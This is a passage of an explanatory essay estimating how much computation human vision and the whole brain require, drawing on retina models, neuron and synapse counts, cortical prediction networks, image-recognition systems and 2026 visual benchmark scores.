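An estimate based on the retina's neurons and synapses also falls between Moravec's figure and the networks'. Meister says "point neuron" models, which treat each neuron as a single unit without its branching structure, predict the retina's output well. Running Izhikevich's simplified neuron model, at 13 FLOP per millisecond, for each of the retina's 100 million neurons would take 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that the retina has about a billion synapses, and one operation per synapse every millisecond would add 10¹² FLOP/s. The total of about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s is a fifth of the convolutional network's figure and a fiftieth of the recurrent network's. Meister thinks a program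 could use less computation, because the retina's circuits are so regular that the program could compute the activity of whole groups of cells together.

A reasonable figure seems to be 10¹¹ FLOP/s for computing the retina's features and 10¹² for reproducing its spikes, though both are rough. On these figures, computing the features without reproducing exact firing takes about a tenth of the computation, and much of the remaining gap between Moravec's estimate and those based on networks comes from the networks' size.

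The choice between the two figures for human-like vision depends on how much of the detail in the spikes the brain uses. Chichilnisky says that researchers can't yet tell whether a given error in a model would make any difference to a person. Retinal implants could help answer this, because their users could report what they see. So far, the implants' connection to the nerve has limited them, because each electrode stimulates many fibres at once and the designers don't know in advance which ones.

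### From one retina to a whole brain

Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds at least as much uncertainty as estimating the retina's computation. Carlsmith compares the brain with the retina in several ways and applies each ratio to Moravec's figure and to the figures for the two networks.

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the convolutional network's 10¹³ | From the recurrent network's 10¹⁴ |
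|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

The results range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations per second. Five of these eight orders of magnitude come from the estimates for the retina, and the other three come from the choice of ratio.

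Neurons and synapses give such different ratios because retinal neurons have few connections. The retina has a billion synapses and 100 million neurons, or ten synapses per neuron, while the brain has a thousand to ten thousand per neuron. The ratios based on mass vary mostly because estimates of the retina's mass differ. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams in 2008, while Sarpeshkar calculated 0.4 grams from the retina's area and thickness. Moravec also used a smaller multiplier in an earlier essay, *The Age of Robots*, where he scaled the same billion operations up to 10¹³ for the brain.

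Moravec used chess to check his later figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second. This is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a specialized machine. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency.

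In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg challenged Moravec's scaling from the retina to the whole brain. He argued that the retina may be a poor sample of the brain because it is highly optimized and regular in structure. It is also flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. Because the tissues are so different, he preferred to compare them by neuron count rather than volume. With 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons in the brain and 10⁸ in the retina, his ratio was 1,000 to 10,000.

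Sandberg concluded that Moravec's 10¹⁴ might be ten to a hundred times too small. But multiplying 10⁹ by Sandberg's ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10¹² to 10¹³, which would make Moravec's figure ten to a hundred times too large. A separate estimate in the same comment, based on connections between groups of cortical neurons, does support a higher figure, 10¹⁶.

Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons. Two small neurons take the same materials and energy as one twice as large, so he expected evolution to maximize the useful computation in each unit of volume. One neuron with ten thousand synapses, he suggested, might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He accepted that the retina is unusual but thought his estimate of 10¹⁴ could be either too high or too low as a result. It could be too high because vision is so important, and the retina has to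 be so thin and transparent, that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into other tissue. It could also be too low, since the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent and may have evolved better designs.

His argument about volume is reasonable, but it assumes that evolution was equally successful throughout the nervous system. Nobody has shown how much useful computation a cubic millimetre of cortex does, so we have no good reason to prefer one row of the table over the others.

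Retina researchers are more sympathetic to scaling up than Sandberg was. Meister says the retina isn't particularly simple, since it probably has about a hundred cell types and very intricate circuits. He would accept an estimate scaled up from the retina as an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain, though he hadn't done the calculation. Some cortical neurons need two point-neuron models instead of one, but that only doubles the computation. He also expects AI systems with human abilities to need less computation than this limit, because the brain uses many unreliable neurons to represent a quantity that a computer can store as one number.

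Chichilnisky calls the retina a very reasonable "null hypothesis" for the brain, meaning a default assumption to keep until evidence contradicts it. In his view, neuroscientists tend to discover things in the brain 20 to 40 years after they find them in the retina. He expects the brain to change more with experience than the retina does, but sees this as a difference of degree.

Carlsmith estimates 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s from the two networks and 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from counting the brain's parts. He treats the higher estimate as weak evidence that the brain needs more computation than the lower one suggests. If the networks are ten to a hundred times larger than necessary, this evidence is even weaker.

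Moravec's 1978 calculation estimates the computation for vision alone by treating the visual system as a thousand layers, each doing about as much work as he estimated for the retina. Using the revised figures of 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s for each layer would give 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for human vision, compared with his 1.6 × 10¹². But the multiplier of a thousand is based on the thickness of the cortex, which has more connections than the retina and far more feedback, so its layers could each need more computation. They could also need much less if later layers process only the currently relevant parts of the scene. Studying the retina can't settle whether they do, because the retina processes the whole image before the rest of the brain selects what to look for.

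## What do estimates based on counting neurons and synapses give?

A mechanistic estimate is based on counts of the cortex's neurons and synapses. Unlike scaling up from the retina, it doesn't assume that the cortex computes much as the retina does. Carlsmith makes such an estimate for the whole brain, and the same method can give a figure for vision.

### The cost of a spike

When a neuron fires, its spike travels to thousands of synapses. At each synapse it can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving neuron, which fires in turn if its voltage passes a threshold. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the average number of spikes each receives per second and by the FLOP needed to model the effect of one spike:

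(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The number of synapses is uncertain partly because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Estimates of the spike rate rely mainly on energy budgets like Lennie's. Many older estimates used about 100 spikes per second, which would raise the result at least a hundredfold. Recordings can make neurons seem more active than they are, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's V1 are nearly silent.

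The lowest estimate per spike, 1 FLOP, is a single addition. The program adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, and it doesn't need to multiply because a spike is either present or absent. In a real neuron, the effect of a spike builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose synapse count for the retina appeared earlier, allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers Sarpeshkar's and leaves room for processes that neuroscientists don't yet understand.

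He expects the changes in synapses during learning to fit within the same range. Other kinds of signal probably add little, because they are slower, less precise or less frequent. For instance, a neuron may fire several hundred times for each packet of neuropeptides (large signalling molecules) it releases.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the whole brain, given the right software. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. Neuroscientists have not reached a consensus, and several of those Carlsmith consulted were open to much higher figures.

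### A figure for the visual cortex

Carlsmith estimates that V1 has 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ neurons and the whole visual cortex has 10⁹ to 10¹⁰. Zheng and Meister's description of V1 implies 10⁹ neurons, which is within Carlsmith's range for V1.

We can get a rough figure for vision by applying Carlsmith's method to a visual cortex of 5 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each. This is an illustration, not one of Carlsmith's own estimates.

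- **Synapses:** 5 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 5 × 10¹³
- **Spikes arriving at synapses each second:** 5 × 10¹³ × (0.1 to 1) = 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹³
- **Computation:** 1 to 100 FLOP for each of these spikes = 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

The higher spike rate probably fits someone looking at a busy street better. Lennie calculated that the energy available to the visual cortex during a rich display supports an average of 0.8 to 2 spikes per second. At 1 spike per second, the result is 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. However, 10,000 synapses per neuron is at the top of the usual range, and using 1,000 would make every figure ten times smaller. The full range, from all the lowest values to all the highest, is 10¹¹ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

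This calculation has no term for the share of the image that people end up using. The cortex receives only what the eye has sampled, so a count of its neurons already includes the saving from selective sampling, and the result should not be divided by 40 to account for it again.

### When silence saves computation

Sparse activity does affect the estimate, through the spike rate. A program could instead spend 1 FLOP on every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived:

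5 × 10¹³ synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Counting only the spikes, still at 1 FLOP each, gives 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Low activity therefore reduces the estimated computation for synapses by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The choice between counting spikes and counting time steps also explains much of the gap between Carlsmith's range and the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap's figure. The roadmap counts time steps and gives 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a brain made of spiking neurons.

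A silent synapse costs nothing in a simple model because it adds nothing to the receiving neuron's voltage. The voltage itself changes during the silence, since it gradually leaks away. But if leaking is all that happens, the program can calculate the result in one step:

V(t) = V₀ × e^(−t/τ)

V₀ is the voltage just after the last spike arrived, t is the time since then, and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks. Calculating the voltage after 50 milliseconds without a spike takes no more arithmetic than calculating it after one millisecond.

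This shortcut fails when several processes affect one another. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the voltage opens and closes channels in the cell's membrane, and the channels change the voltage. No simple formula gives the result after 50 milliseconds, so the program has to work through the interval in small steps. It also has to do this if synapses keep changing between spikes in complicated ways as part of learning.

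The program also has to work out whether each neuron fires, even if most stay silent. The amount of computation this takes depends on the neuron model.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 5 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Izhikevich's simplified model, updated every millisecond | 13,000 | 6.5 × 10¹³ |
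| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | 6 × 10¹⁵ |

A large brain simulation from 2009 combined the two methods, updating every neuron at every time step but computing a synapse only when a spike arrived. With Izhikevich's neurons and 1 FLOP per spike, simulating a visual cortex this way would take 7 × 10¹³ to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s if the synapses were also updated at every step. That reduces the computation only 400- to 700-fold, and the reduction could never exceed about 800-fold, even if the neurons hardly fired, because updating them would still take 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

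Some methods might reduce the computation needed for checking. Sarpeshkar appears to count a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron's computation only when it fires, at 1,200 FLOP per spike. That would bring the 6 × 10¹⁵ in the table down to between 6 × 10¹¹ and 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, but it leaves unexplained how a program would detect when to do the calculation. Paul Christiano, the technical adviser mentioned earlier, suggests collecting a neuron's inputs over many time steps and then calculating all its spikes for that period at once. If a program could do this every 10 milliseconds with 13 FLOP per neuron, checking 5 billion neurons would take 6.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

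These figures also leave out the multiplications by zero that ordinary neural-network programs perform. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* accepts 10¹⁴ spikes per second as the better middle estimate for the brain, but objects that these operations are highly sparse and that a graphics processor runs such operations very differently from a neural circuit. A processor rated at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s may therefore handle far fewer than 10¹⁴ scattered spikes per second.

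### How much does one neuron compute?

The simple models in the table treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. In a real neuron, inputs arrive on dendrites, the branches that carry signals to the cell body, and a branch can respond much more strongly to several inputs together than to the same inputs one at a time. Carlsmith considers this the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

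Dario Amodei, who was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that dendrites can't add much computation. Their branches join like those of a tree, so there can't be more branching points than inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, where an addition takes 1 FLOP and the function that turns a sum into a response takes 10. One version of the neuron adds all the inputs at the cell body. The other first combines them in ten groups of 100, one for each branch.

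His comparison assumes that the program processes every input at every step. The result is different when inputs are sparse. If each input fires once a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond.

| What the program computes each millisecond | Single point | Ten branches |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 1,010 FLOP | 1,120 FLOP |
| Only the arriving spike, then every branch and the cell body | 11 FLOP | 121 FLOP |
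| Only the arriving spike, its branch and the cell body | 11 FLOP | 23 FLOP |

Including the branches adds about 11% to the computation per neuron when the program processes every input, but multiplies it by 11 when the program processes only spikes. Skipping branches that received no spikes avoids most of that increase. This works only if those branches don't change while they receive no spikes. In real neurons they may, because many synapses have NMDA receptors, whose effects last relatively long and depend on the local voltage.

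NMDA receptors account for one of the highest estimates of how much computation a neuron does. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of a neuron from layer 5 of the cortex. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each to predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond. It also explained 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage. When they removed the NMDA effects from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

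Carlsmith calculates the cost of the seven-layer network for each millisecond in multiply-and-add steps, which take 2 FLOP each:

- **First layer:** 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels ≈ 5.7 million
- **Other six layers:** 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

The total is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. Five billion such neurons would need 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of the range given above for the visual cortex.

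Sparse activity would reduce this by less than a factor of three. If each input fired once a second, about 45 of the 44,730 values entering the first layer would be nonzero at any moment, so a program that skipped the zeros could avoid almost all of that layer's computation. But the other six layers, which account for more than a third of the total, would still have to run.

There are good reasons to doubt that vision needs anything like 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues say that a much smaller network might imitate the same neuron. They also required their network to reproduce the cell's voltage and the exact timing of its spikes, and the brain may not depend on either. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a real neuron to recognize handwritten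 digits, which their network could presumably learn to do. If the neuron learned the task, this would be strong evidence that single neurons do a lot of useful computation, but Christiano was very sceptical that it would.

Simpler models have also done well. In Poirazi and colleagues (2003), a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a different detailed neuron model, compared with 82% for a single layer. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay station between the eye and V1, a simple threshold model predicted 90.5% of a neuron's spiking activity while the eye was seeing patterns. Predicting a real cell is a better test than imitating another model, but cells in the cortex may be harder to predict. Moore and colleagues (2017) found that dendrites in living animals produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell bodies. If each of those local spikes contributes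 to the computation, the low firing rates in Carlsmith's estimate understate how active the cortex is.

Carlsmith concludes that running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every neuron is probably more than enough. In the example, this takes 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, slightly more than the highest figure for the synapses. Izhikevich's model, which Carlsmith considers a decent default, takes about a hundredth as much computation as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

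Nobody has confirmed the method by building a working brain this way. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but no simulation behaves like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Researchers still don't know enough about what the worm's neurons do, and this seems to be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

### Why counting parts can overstate the computation

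The same kind of count greatly overestimates how much computation a computer chip can perform. Nvidia's V100, an AI processor, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, which can each switch roughly 10⁹ times a second. Counting each possible switch as one FLOP gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual limit of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The count is too high because a single FLOP takes many transistors working together.

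Neurons may also work in groups that a program could each represent with a single number, as Meister suggests. How much this reduces the computation would depend on how the neurons are connected. Two groups of 100 neurons each can have up to 10,000 connections between them, and a program could replace all of these with a single connection. If the neurons in a group instead received their inputs from entirely different places, the program could merge few of the connections.

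Even then, this reduction can't simply be multiplied by the reduction from low activity. A neuron that fires once every ten seconds takes little computation in a program that counts spikes, but a group's shared number might change a hundred times a second. Suppose a program replaced the 5 billion neurons with 50 million groups, each receiving input from 1,000 others. With 100 updates a second and 2 FLOP per connection, it would need 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is far less than 5 × 10¹⁶ but twice the lowest estimate based on spikes.

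The recordings described earlier also limit how far such merging could go, because activity in mouse V1 varies in far more than ten independent ways. The V100 comparison shows that counting parts can give a far too high estimate, but we can't use it to work out the size of the overestimate for the brain, because transistors and neurons do such different jobs.

### Networks that predict cortical neurons

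A program can learn to predict neurons' responses directly from what the animal sees, without imitating each neuron's parts. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on recordings of about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice, which were shown natural videos for more than 900 minutes in total. The network learned a core, shared across mice, that turns video into 512 features at each position in the image. To predict a neuron's activity, it takes a weighted sum of the features at one position and applies an exponential function. To model a new mouse, the researchers kept the core and fitted only the smaller parts around it.

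They applied the network to the mouse in the MICrONS project. The project recorded the responses of more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. The median correlation between predicted and real responses was 0.58 to 0.76 across recording sessions, where 1 is the best any model could do given the noise in the recordings. Squaring these figures suggests that the network captured roughly a third to three-fifths of the predictable variation in a typical neuron's responses.

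The MICrONS tissue contains about 500 million synapses, so Carlsmith's method gives 5 × 10⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for it. For comparison, the network's last step takes about 3,600 FLOP to find the 512 features at a neuron's exact position, because the program has to blend the values at four neighbouring points, and about 1,000 more for the weighted sum. At 30 video frames a second, this comes to about 1.4 × 10⁵ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for 70,000 neurons. The last step alone therefore takes about as much computation as a fairly high mechanistic estimate, and the core adds to this, although all the neurons share it.

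The network computes a prediction for every neuron in every frame, so low neural activity doesn't reduce its computation. Wang and colleagues also didn't try to keep the computation small. The comparison gives no sign that the mechanistic estimate is thousands of times too high, though it doesn't show that the tissue needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. It also can't test how much computation precise timing requires, because the microscope measured each neuron only six or seven times a second.

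Predictions can improve without a much larger network. Wang and colleagues' network was 25% to 46% more accurate than the best earlier model on the same recordings, and they attribute most of the gains to more training data. Adding an attention mechanism, a method common in recent AI systems, made little difference when they trained on all the data. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that networks with only four convolutional layers predicted mouse neurons at least as well as much deeper ones.

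The mouse results may not carry over to people, because primates process images through more stages. Some of the extra computation may also happen within a single area. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used a foundation model of the MICrONS mouse and found that V1 neurons tolerate more image variation than the neurons that send them signals, even within the same cortical layers.

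V4 in monkeys is a more demanding test because its neurons respond to complex shapes. Standard network models of V4 use hundreds of filters. In *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020) tried to find a smaller set of filters for each neuron by compressing the network. In 2023, Benjamin Cowley and colleagues reported a much larger reduction. They trained a large group of networks to predict V4 responses, then trained small networks to copy the group's predictions. The small networks were about as accurate, with about 5,000 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

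*Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) uses a similar method to model a stretch of V4. Its compact network takes in colour images of 100 by 100 pixels and predicts the average activity in squares of cortex 90 micrometres wide. About 1,000 neurons lie beneath each square, at the density implied by the crowding study described earlier. The network can map which parts of V4 respond to an image, but its predictions don't show whether a single average can replace those thousand neurons.

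Cowley and colleagues' result is better evidence that large networks are much larger than necessary, because it concerns individual neurons. However, a network with 5,000 times fewer parameters doesn't necessarily need 5,000 times fewer FLOP, since a convolutional network uses each parameter at many places in the image. The small networks for different neurons also had similar filters in their early layers. A program could apply those filters once and share the results among many neurons, so each additional V4 neuron would require only its own last few steps.

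## What do estimates based on image-recognition systems give?

A functional estimate can also start from the number of operations an image-recognition network uses, which engineers know. Nobody has measured how much of the visual cortex's work the network does, or how much more computation it would need to do that work as well as a person, and the estimate depends on both.

### Carlsmith's estimate from 2020

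Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, which he also compared with the retina models. The network sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into 1,000 categories. Its five guesses for each photograph include the right label about 95% of the time, and at least one person has scored 94.9% on the same task. The network uses about 10⁹ FLOP per photograph. People can recognize about ten images a second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate.

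The rest of the estimate is a short formula:

C = 10¹⁰ × k / s

Here k is how many times more computation the network would need to reach a fully human level, and s is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes to this kind of task. Carlsmith tries three pairs of guesses for k and s and scales each resulting estimate up to the whole brain. Without that scaling, the estimates cover vision alone.

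| Case | Share of visual cortex (s) | Increase needed (k) | FLOP/s for the visual cortex | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 | 10¹² | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 100 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The lowest value of k, 10, accounts for the eye's higher resolution. EfficientNet-B2 takes in about 150,000 numbers per photograph, while the optic nerve has a million fibres, and Carlsmith rounds the ratio up. The middle value comes from BiT-L, a network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs and uses about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith admits that he made up the extra factor of ten in the highest value.

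The highest figure for vision is about 3,000 times the lowest, because k varies by a factor of 100 and s by a factor of 30. The figures overlap with the mechanistic estimate of 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for someone looking at a busy street. Carlsmith treats the corresponding overlap for the whole brain as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low. Getting a whole-brain figure well above that range would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only a thousandth of the computation of a model that does 1% of V1's work.

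Unlike the mechanistic estimate, the figure for EfficientNet-B2 includes every multiplication by zero. Carlsmith cites a white paper suggesting that 50% to 98% of a network's multiplications are by zero. The paper is from Cerebras, which makes AI chips designed to skip these operations. Leaving them out would lower the functional estimate by a factor of 2 to 50.

### Estimates from other networks

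The researcher Eric Drexler made similar estimates in 2019 and got lower results. Baidu's speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP/s to transcribe one speaker. Drexler assumed that the same job occupies more than 0.1% of a human brain, which gives at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. Google's translation system needs about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. Assuming that translation occupies 1% of the brain, he got 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

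These figures are low mainly because Drexler treats the systems as already close to human level (k = 1) and assigns them fairly large shares of the brain. With the same k and a share of 0.1%, EfficientNet-B2 would also give 10¹³ FLOP/s for the brain.

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a much larger vision network, CoAtNet-7. It needs 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, or 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at ten images a second. The post assumes that this network does the work of V1, with its 280 million neurons, and scales up to the brain's 86 billion:

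2.6 × 10¹³ × (86 × 10⁹ / 280 × 10⁶) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

This is within Carlsmith's middle range, but only because two differences offset each other. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2, which is more than Carlsmith's largest k. But the post assigns the network all of V1, while Carlsmith assigns it 1% in the high case. Using CoAtNet-7 with a 1% share would give a whole-brain figure of 8 × 10¹⁷.

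The post reconsiders its data and concludes that none of the networks it found does everything that a whole region of the brain does. V1 and the areas after it also process motion, combine what the eye sees across fixations, and help to build a three-dimensional model of the surroundings. No program at the time did these things as well as people.

### What share of the cortex does a network replace?

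Carlsmith's biggest doubt is whether s means anything. He compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A wheelbarrow and a horse can both move a load, but the question has no answer, so we can't even say that the wheelbarrow does at least a millionth of what the legs do. For the same reason, choosing a very small s doesn't make the estimate cautious.

The main reply is that image-recognition networks resemble the visual cortex more than a wheelbarrow resembles a leg. Their early layers contain edge detectors much like those in V1, and some later units respond to curves, as V4 neurons do. Researchers have also used a network to design images that made chosen V4 neurons in monkeys fire faster than natural pictures do. Carlsmith even derives a rough number from recordings of 307 neurons in monkey V1. In about half of the neurons, the image accounted for a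 usable share of the variation in firing, averaging 28%. A network trained to recognize objects predicted about half of that:

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7%

A share of 7% is larger than Carlsmith's middle guess, so using it would lower the estimate. But predicting 7% of the variation in V1's activity is different from doing 7% of its work. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording points out that one trivial fact about a computer can explain half of the variation in its transistors' activity.

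The same neurons can also do several jobs at once. In mice, the activity of V1 neurons that respond to pictures also varies with how the animal is moving, and their response to an identical landmark changes with the mouse's position in a virtual corridor. If recognition shares its neurons with other work, no separate part of the cortex corresponds to the image-recognition network.

Carlsmith also defends the method by contrasting vision with arithmetic. A person needs a great deal of neural activity to multiply two 32-bit numbers, while a computer needs one FLOP, so neural activity is a poor guide to how much computation multiplication requires. It should be a better guide for recognizing predators and food, because natural selection would have favoured brains that do this efficiently. This supports using vision as the test case, but it doesn't determine the value of s.

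An estimate for vision alone can avoid using s. If one system could do everything that human vision does, the computation needed to run it would be the answer, and it wouldn't matter which neurons the system replaced. The hard part would be deciding what the system has to do, and how well.

### What counts as human-level vision

Naming the main object in a picture is a small part of seeing. Kate Storrs, a vision scientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, describes core vision as understanding the world as a three-dimensional space of objects that one can move through. Locating every object in a picture is a modest step toward that. EfficientDet-D7, a network designed to do this efficiently, uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. At ten images a second, it needs 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

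Adding more categories takes much less computation. People can tell apart perhaps 30,000 kinds of object, by a generous estimate, and know about 5,000 faces. If a network's last layer computes a score for each category from 1,000 features, at 2 FLOP per feature, scoring 30,000 categories would take 6 × 10⁷ FLOP, or 6% of what EfficientNet-B2 uses. This assumes that the same features are enough to distinguish all 30,000 categories. If fine distinctions need new features, the earlier layers would have to grow as well.

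The choice of test pictures matters as much as the choice of task. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove the regularities that networks rely on in other collections. Recognition systems' accuracy was 40 to 45% lower on ObjectNet than on other tests. By 2020 the much larger BiT-L reached 80% accuracy on it when allowed five guesses per picture, which is why Carlsmith based his middle case on the computation BiT-L uses. A 2018 experiment compared networks with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The networks were more than 5% more accurate on ordinary pictures, but people generally did better on altered ones, such as pictures with added noise.

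On ImageNet itself, some networks are now as accurate as people. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of networks with five people who had spent a year labelling most of the test photographs. This version of the test accepts several labels when a photograph shows several objects. 111 networks (30%) were as accurate as the people, and four were more accurate.

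A high score on a test that looks harder can be weaker evidence of visual ability. MMMU consists of college-level questions about diagrams, charts and other images, but one model answered 42.9% of them correctly without seeing any images. Test designers have therefore turned to puzzles that require little knowledge and are hard to solve without seeing the images.

### Tests of basic visual skill

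*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) collects 388 such puzzles, based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The solver may have to follow one line through a tangle, find the shadow that matches an object, count stacked blocks (including hidden ones), or complete a pattern. The researchers included a puzzle only after two experts agreed on its answer.

On a test of child-level visual perception, adults scored 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, below six-year-olds. On counting blocks, no model scored above 20.5%, while people got every one right, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. *KidVis* (2026), a second test of this kind, also reported large shortfalls in leading models that month.

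These results were out of date within months. Moonshot AI's summer 2026 model card for *Kimi K3* lists much higher BabyVision scores for models that could also write and run Python programs.

| Solver | BabyVision score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | January 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | Summer 2026, with Python |
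| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | Summer 2026, with Python |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | Summer 2026, with Python |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | Summer 2026, with Python |
| Adults | 94.1% | |

Claude Fable 5 scores within four points of adults. Python may account for much of the rise, since a program can enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel. On ZeroBench, a set of much harder visual questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 23% without Python and 46% with it. A model that solves a maze by running a search program matches people on the task without showing that it can see the route as they do.

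The form of the answer matters too. People often solve such puzzles by drawing on the picture, but most models have to answer in words. When Chen and colleagues let image and video generators draw their answers, the generators showed promise at tracking lines and spotting small differences but were still unreliable.

None of these tests covers all of vision. A test that uses still pictures doesn't measure whether a machine can judge the speed of a bus or step around a puddle in time. But BabyVision covers several abilities that ImageNet leaves out, and models have nearly matched adults on it, so the computation those models use is a better starting point for an estimate than the computation EfficientNet-B2 uses.

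### What the newer systems cost to run

Most recent vision systems cut a picture into patches, turn each patch into an image token and pass the tokens through a large network. For every token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The cost is therefore roughly

FLOP per image = 2 × parameters × tokens

At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a vision network with a billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹² FLOP to process an image of 1,000 tokens, about 2,000 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which can become substantial when there are many tokens.

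Kimi K3 is a useful example because Moonshot AI has published its size. It has a vision encoder (the part that turns pictures into features) with 401 million parameters, and a much larger language model that uses those features to answer questions. The full model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 104 billion are active for any one token. If patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. At ten pictures a second, the two parts need

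- **Vision encoder:** 2 × 4.01 × 10⁸ × 1,024 × 10 ≈ 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s
- **Full model:** 2 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 1,024 × 10 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Other leading open models are similar in size. Roboflow's *Qwen3.8-Max for Vision* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max activates about 95 billion parameters, which puts its computation within 10% of Kimi K3's.

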